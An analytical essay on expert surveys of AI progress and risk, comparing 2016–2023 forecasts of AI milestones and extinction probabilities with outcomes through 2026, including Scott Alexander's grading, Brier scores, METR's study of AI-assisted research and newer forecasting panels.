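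Later rounds of the survey allow a rough test. If researchers were waiting for AI to come closer, their sense of urgency should have risen as their predicted dates became earlier.

| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | 39% | 54% |
| It is among the most important in the field | 5% | 13% |
| Work on it now is less valuable than other work | 63% | 30% |
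| Work on it now is more valuable than other work | 8% | 31% |
| It is harder than other problems | 33% | 57% |
| The explosion argument is likely or quite likely to be correct | 29% | 29% |

Alexander hoped that support for prioritizing safety research would pass 50% in the next survey. The post put it at 47% in 2016, though Grace and colleagues now give 49% for that year. Support reached 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The share who wanted "much more" priority rose from 12% to 34%.

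The timing does not support the explanation that researchers were simply waiting. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected wait for HLMI shortened by about eight years, mostly because six years had passed, and support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points. Over the next year, the wait shortened by another 13 years, but support rose by only two points. Researchers may have found the arguments more convincing by 2022. They may also have found it less embarrassing to agree with them, which would fit Alexander's pessimistic reading. Support for safety research grew even though the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout.

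Many researchers also remained doubtful about other people's concerns about AI risk. In 2023, 55% said these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

### Whether the wording objection applies to the risk answers

If wording can move an estimated date by decades, it may also distort estimates of the probability of extinction. Grace raised this possibility in her summary of the 2016 results, writing that the 5% might turn out to be a "misuse of small probabilities".

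An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) gives good reason to worry about this. They asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. Some saw the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, before answering in the form "1-in-X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others'. A drop of that size would turn 5% into roughly one in 15 million.

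Grace replied in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She pointed out that the 2023 round had four versions of the question, and that their medians were all 5% or 10%:

| Question | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI, such as human extinction | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
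| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 10% |

These answers vary much less than the dates, but they are not quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the last probability should not be higher than the second. More importantly, researchers answered all four versions with a percentage, so the results can't show what they would have said in the form that Karger and colleagues used.

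Grace also replies to that experiment by arguing that someone who really believes the chance is one in a million should enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for tiny numbers. She knew of only one observation of the effect, and nobody had shown that the lower answers were more accurate. The first reply is the weakest, because the college graduates also gave a few per cent when they answered in percentages. AI researchers may be less prone to the effect because they have more practice with numbers, but the direct test would be to give half of the next sample the "1-in-X" form.

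Other surveys suggest that the exact figure is uncertain even without a change of format. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of 524 machine learning researchers, in which the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the 2019 survey had reworded many of the questions. In a separate part of their project, Karger and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

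Critics have also suggested that worried researchers are more likely to take the survey. Grace responds that the invitation was vague and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. People who had thought "little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction.

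This is good evidence that the 5% did not come from committed worriers, but it is weaker evidence about the 85% who never replied. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had not replied, two of the twelve who answered said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. The 5% from people who had thought little about the subject may also be as improvised as many of the dates were. Those who had thought a lot about it gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, though they may have done so much thinking because they were already concerned.

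Grace defends the numbers mainly as evidence of what researchers believe and does not claim that they are a reliable forecast. That evidence is enough to refute the claim that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction. Even this use depends a little on the question format, since a researcher who would answer "one in 15 million" is hardly worried. The questions that did not ask for a probability are better evidence. In 2023, half of the respondents saw an extra example of safety research, on measuring and reducing bias in AI, and it made no significant difference to how much they wanted safety research prioritized. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

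## How the forecasts turned out and what Alexander concluded later

In 2017 Alexander could test the forecasts only for consistency, because hardly any of the survey's dates had arrived. That test couldn't show whether the forecasts were accurate, since people who agree can all be wrong, and when people give conflicting answers to two versions of a question, one answer or the average of both can still be close to the truth. The survey's 32 milestones made it possible to test accuracy. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years, and that decade ended in mid-2026.

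### Alexander's grades in 2023

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander graded the milestone forecasts after seven years. He compared the year when AI first reached each milestone with the median answer to the fixed-probability question, and found the panel "just right". By his count, AI reached six milestones sooner than forecast and six later. Only one, beating the best human players at Angry Birds, fell outside the range between the respondents' 10% and 90% dates. The panel had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year.

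Alexander's own table makes the forecasts look slightly less accurate. Six milestones came early, two came on time and eight were late, unless the smallest misses count as on time. Of those eight, three came up to a year late and five were still unmet after their forecast dates had passed (telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, a test on Atari games and folding laundry). The range was also an easy test to pass, because by mid-2023 the 90% date had arrived for only three milestones. Angry Birds was the one failure among those three.

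Levermore (2023), who had scored the same forecasts for AI Impacts three months earlier, judged that AI had reached ten milestones and that the panel had expected about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

Here p is the probability given to a milestone, and o is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The panel scored 0.21. It would have scored 0.27 if all its waiting times had been one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had been two-thirds as long, so it had the overall pace about right.

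The panel did less well at picking which milestones would come first. A forecaster who knew that AI would reach ten of the 32, but not which ten, and gave each a 31% chance would score 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21, the same as the panel. Levermore's method rounded the panel's probabilities down, which probably hurt its score. When he shuffled the dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. The respondents therefore had only a limited idea of the order.

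The two graders disagreed only about the history essay milestone, which Levermore marked as unmet. He published two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US History exam, which includes essays.

That milestone also shows how inconsistent answers make accuracy harder to measure. The 2023 date comes from people who were asked for a year. According to AI Impacts, people who were asked for a probability gave the essay a 25% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within twenty, which puts the even-odds date at 2036. Had Alexander graded those answers, he would have found the forecast thirteen years too late on the milestone that impressed him most. The two wordings don't always produce such different answers. Levermore checked ten milestones and found that asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, an earlier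 one for two and the same one for three.

### The 2022 panel and Platt's law

Grace repeated the questions in 2022, and the new panel did much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached before the panel's median dates and none that it had reached later. AI had reached eight of the nine before the respondents thought it had even a 10% chance of doing so, and some before the survey took place. A poker program called Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

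Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask them about something AI could already do, and so read the poker question as harder than it was. Alexander could check this using ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed. His judges credited it with five milestones that AI had not reached before, so those questions were fair. Respondents had predicted that AI would take between four and ten years to reach those milestones.

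The count of nine to nil is too harsh, though. None of the 2022 panel's median dates fell before 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander wrote. The eight surprises are better evidence, because only about three of the 32 milestones should have beaten their 10% dates if those dates had been well judged. Alexander also credited AI with transcribing speech and generating video from a new angle when he graded the first panel, but not when he graded the second. Including these two milestones would add two misses to the second panel's total.

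To explain why one group of experts looked so good and the next, six years later, looked so bad, Alexander started from Platt's law, a half-joking rule named after Charles Platt that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about thirty years away. Thirty years is near enough to interest an audience, but far enough that nobody asks for the technical details and the forecaster will have retired. Alexander suspected that respondents dated the milestones in a similar way, by naming a number of years that sounded reasonable. If people say "six years" about any problem that seems hard but solvable, they will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI solves the problem in 2023, the first group will look prescient and the second foolish, although both guessed in the same way.

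He tested the idea by measuring how far each date had moved between the surveys. A panel with a firm and unchanged view would have kept the same dates, while a panel that always named the same distance would have pushed them back six years. The median milestone slipped by three years, halfway between the two. (The mean slip was only about one year, because three dates had moved much earlier: proving publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam mathematics competition by 24 and writing a bestseller by 14.)

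A slip of three years doesn't prove much alone, since a panel might have good reason to push back its date for a laundry-folding robot if robotics has disappointed. But the same tables show another sign of the habit. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. Respondents do seem to have favoured round numbers, as Alexander supposed, but the number they favoured had halved, so they had also noticed that AI was moving faster.

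### Why he gave a range anyway

The essay was just as critical of the other forecasts it covered. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users had taken about twenty years off their date for general AI after the language model GPT-3 appeared, added about fifteen back, and then moved the date earlier again in 2022. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had built a model based on the computing power needed to match a human brain. Her median estimate moved from 2052 to 2040 in two years.

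Alexander asked whether he could have replaced the whole article with "WE DON'T KNOW", and decided against it because he thought the forecasts contained a little information, which was better than none. Even the belief that AI that outperforms people at everything is likelier to arrive in 20 years than in 20 seconds, which almost everyone holds, is a forecast. He also worried that people who hear that nobody can be sure AI is coming soon tend to conclude that it is coming late, and that others make the same mistake in the opposite direction. He concluded that society should plan for transformative AI between 10 and 40 years away, or between 2033 and 2063, "with a wide range for error in either direction".

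The claim about information is the weakest part. It rests partly on a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to reach milestones and the order in which it did. With at most 32 milestones, chance would often produce a correlation that size. The second and third arguments do not depend on it.

The 2023 essay draws a different lesson from the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts than the 2017 post did. In 2017 Alexander used the gap to tell confident people to be less certain. By 2023 he explained it by suggesting that many respondents had probably made up their answers on the spot. He still thought the experts were unsure, but he now wanted readers to take their range seriously instead of substituting their own guess. The two pieces of advice are compatible, because a thirty-year range still allows for considerable uncertainty. It is less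 clear why the range should leave out the answers about full automation, which he mentions only as an arguable exception.

### The milestones after ten years

A few of the forecasts can now be graded with more confidence than in 2023. The table gives both versions of the panel's date, counted from 2016.

| Milestone | Median, people asked for a year | Aggregate forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
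| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2019 | Unmet in mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2022 | Unmet in mid-2023 |
| Write a good history essay | 2023 | 2026 | Met in 2023 |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2026 | 2027 | Close by late 2025 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2050 | Met by late 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2059 | Mostly met in 2026 |

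The first two forecasts had failed by 2023, regardless of what robots and game-playing programs have done since. One possible defence is that the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year "if they chose to", and few such laboratories have made Angry Birds a priority. The median respondent also expected translation at the level of an untrained bilingual person in 2023, but both graders marked it as unmet that year. The forecast for a 5-kilometre street race between a two-legged robot and the fastest human runners is harder to grade, because the median date was 2026 but the aggregate date was 2028.

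For songs, the nearest evidence is from November 2025, when an AI-generated track by an act called Breaking Rust topped Billboard's country downloads chart. A song needs far fewer buyers to top that chart than it needs listeners to reach the Top 40.

The panel was most wrong about mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a harder contest for undergraduates. The best human score was 90. The median respondent in 2016 had given such a result on the Putnam a 5% chance within ten years, or, when asked for a date, a 10% chance by 2031.

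Research mathematics followed within a year. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, and Fortune (2026) reported that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. In October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions. They also note that 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They rated at least three as worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the best-known open problem in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls frontier AI "superhuman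 at finding solutions to open mathematical problems".

However, the milestone required AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems as well. OpenAI's results are substantial progress towards the first requirement. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that a single AI agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt. But the problems were already known, so the results don't show that AI can choose theorems worth proving. Even if that takes another decade, the aggregate forecast of 2059 will have been more than twenty years too late.

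The 2022 respondents were far closer than the 2016 respondents on two mathematics milestones, although they had looked poor in Alexander's essay. They expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in 2027 and to prove publishable theorems in 2037. The shifts in these two forecasts between the surveys were also two of the three large changes that pulled down the mean in Alexander's test of Platt's law. A median across all the milestones hid this improvement in the mathematics forecasts.

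Levermore had noticed in 2023 that AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing and programming and behind them in games and robotics. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a count of milestones, which is why the first panel's overall pace looked right. But HLMI arrives only when AI can do every task, so its date depends on the task that takes longest. Early success with theorems brings HLMI closer only if it speeds up progress on the other tasks.

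### AI research itself

AI research is the most likely place for such a speed-up, but respondents expected it to be the last of the four listed jobs to be automated. When AI Impacts asked how likely this was, the median answer was 0% within ten years and 1% within twenty.

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and including other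 companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

AI makes researchers faster but has not yet replaced them, so the forecast of a 0% chance within ten years was literally correct. The 1% forecast for 2036 now looks much too low. METR's finding supports a point from Alexander's 2017 post, where he wondered why respondents expected other jobs to take decades longer to automate than AI research. AI has begun helping its own developers well before their job is automated. If this continues, dates that respondents chose by picturing progress at its 2016 pace will tend to be too late.

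### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and superforecasters for new predictions every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Many of the questions have answers within a year or two, so the institute can measure accuracy much sooner than was possible with the 2016 survey.

The experts were too cautious about programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey wave from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the model had solved five of 15 problems, so a little luck could have changed the score a lot.

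The same thing happened in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

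The experts' long-range dates were still distant. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happened, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' two answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), even though the definition left out physical work and let the AI cost up to five times as much as a person. The experts' 2050 date was 24 years away, the same distance as the HLMI date in the 2023 ESPAI. Different people answered a different question, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is what Platt's law would predict.

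Wording caused trouble here too. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The report on the results originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained why a forecast about the panel is not a forecast about AI. Suppose you think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, that the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and that the panel would wrongly announce it 20% of the time otherwise. Then your chance that the panel announces rapid progress is

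0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36,

well above the 23% you believe. And the question asked for a share of panelists, which is different again. At least one respondent admitted to having misread it.

The institute corrected the report. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended asking about the panel. He said the organisers can score such a forecast in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". He also said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. Both points are reasonable, but the 23% remains hard to interpret because nobody knows how many respondents answered the question as written. The AGI question is also about what the panel will agree on, so some of the same doubt applies to the date of 2050.

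A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 suggests that accuracy on short-range questions may not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. After a year of results, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 had done about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median forecast was nearly exact on two of five benchmarks and too low on two others. It also found that the median forecast for the combined revenue of three AI companies was $16 billion, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

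### "AI 2027" and Alexander's own date

In April 2025, Alexander and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with a much earlier timeline, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Alexander had approvingly quoted his comments on Metaculus in the 2023 essay.

When Alexander introduced *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he and some of his co-authors had median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and he presented 2027 as a fast but plausible case. His median had still moved to the early end of the range he recommended in 2023, or earlier. In 2023 he had told readers not to replace the experts' range with their own number unless they had, among other things, "a more detailed model than the modelers". *AI 2027* came with detailed models of how quickly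 AI might automate its own development, so he could claim that exception. A year after *AI 2027*, the LEAP experts still placed AGI near the middle of the range he had recommended in 2023.
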